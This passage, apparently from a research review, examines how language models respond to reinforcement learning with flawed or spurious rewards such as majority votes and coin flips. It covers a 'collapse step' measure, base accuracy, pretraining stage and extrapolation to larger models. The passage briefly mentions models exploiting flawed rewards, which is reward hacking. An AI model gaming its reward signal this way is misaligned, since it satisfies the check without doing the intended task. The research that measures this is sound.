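| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Models that collapsed later almost always gained more. The rank correlation between collapse step and gain is 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It is 0.85 for the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, and only 0.07 for the number of parameters. Within a generation of Qwen, the 7B and 8B models did collapse later and gain more than the smaller ones, as expected. But Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed later than Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters.

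The measure also takes fairly little compute. With settings that speed up the collapse, it needed 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for an ordinary training run. The training requires no correct answers, but finding the exact step does, because He and colleagues define reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with the true ones. Their claim that the measure requires no correct answers therefore holds only for the training.

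A model that collapses later can train for longer on its own majority votes, which are a flawed reward. However, the published correlation of 0.99 is between the collapse step and gains from correct rewards, and it comes from only seven models and a 30-problem test. Nobody has shown that the collapse step also predicts losses from coin flips, wrong labels or exploitable errors.

The result also depends on the training problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base didn't collapse within 600 steps when it trained on only 32 or 128 problems, so the step at which a model collapses is comparable only between models trained on the same problems.

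### Size, base accuracy and pretraining stage

There is a stronger theoretical reason to use base accuracy as a predictor than model size, because base accuracy affects how much random errors weaken a GRPO update. But it still fails in important cases. For example, the two OLMo-2 checkpoints started with equal accuracy on arithmetic but gained very different amounts from correct rewards.

Pretraining stage does separate those checkpoints. Mao and colleagues also found a similar order among the checkpoints when they fine-tuned them on examples with the numbers masked, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning alone. But "stage" describes what a developer did, so it can't be compared directly across model families. For instance, coin-flip rewards began to help OLMo-3 later in mid-training than OLMo-2.

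No single number seems to describe how trainable a model is across tasks. The released OLMo-2-7B had the earliest collapse step of the seven models and gained only 0.4 points on the AIME from correct rewards, but an early mid-training checkpoint of the same model gained 85.9 points on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Base accuracy, pass@k and the collapse step can reflect this difference if researchers measure them on the relevant task, whereas the parameter count is the same for every task.

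### Models outside the tested range

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, few train models above 32B parameters, and most use mathematical tasks. They add that contamination of Qwen2.5-Math casts doubt on every result the model produced on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

So much of the evidence comes from one developer's models that it is hard to tell whether any relation between model size and the effect of spurious rewards holds across families. Qwen also differs from other families in ways that matter for spurious rewards, since it improves when rewards are assigned by coin flip. In the table of size comparisons, only the Llama and OLMo3 rows compare sizes within a family that isn't known to be Qwen.

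Claims about larger models therefore rely on extrapolation. Zhu and Kang's runs at up to 685B parameters don't reveal a trend, and 685B is more than four doublings above 32B. In Yao and colleagues' results, extending a trend by two doublings, from 8B to 32B, underestimated exploitation of the structure-only reward by more than half.
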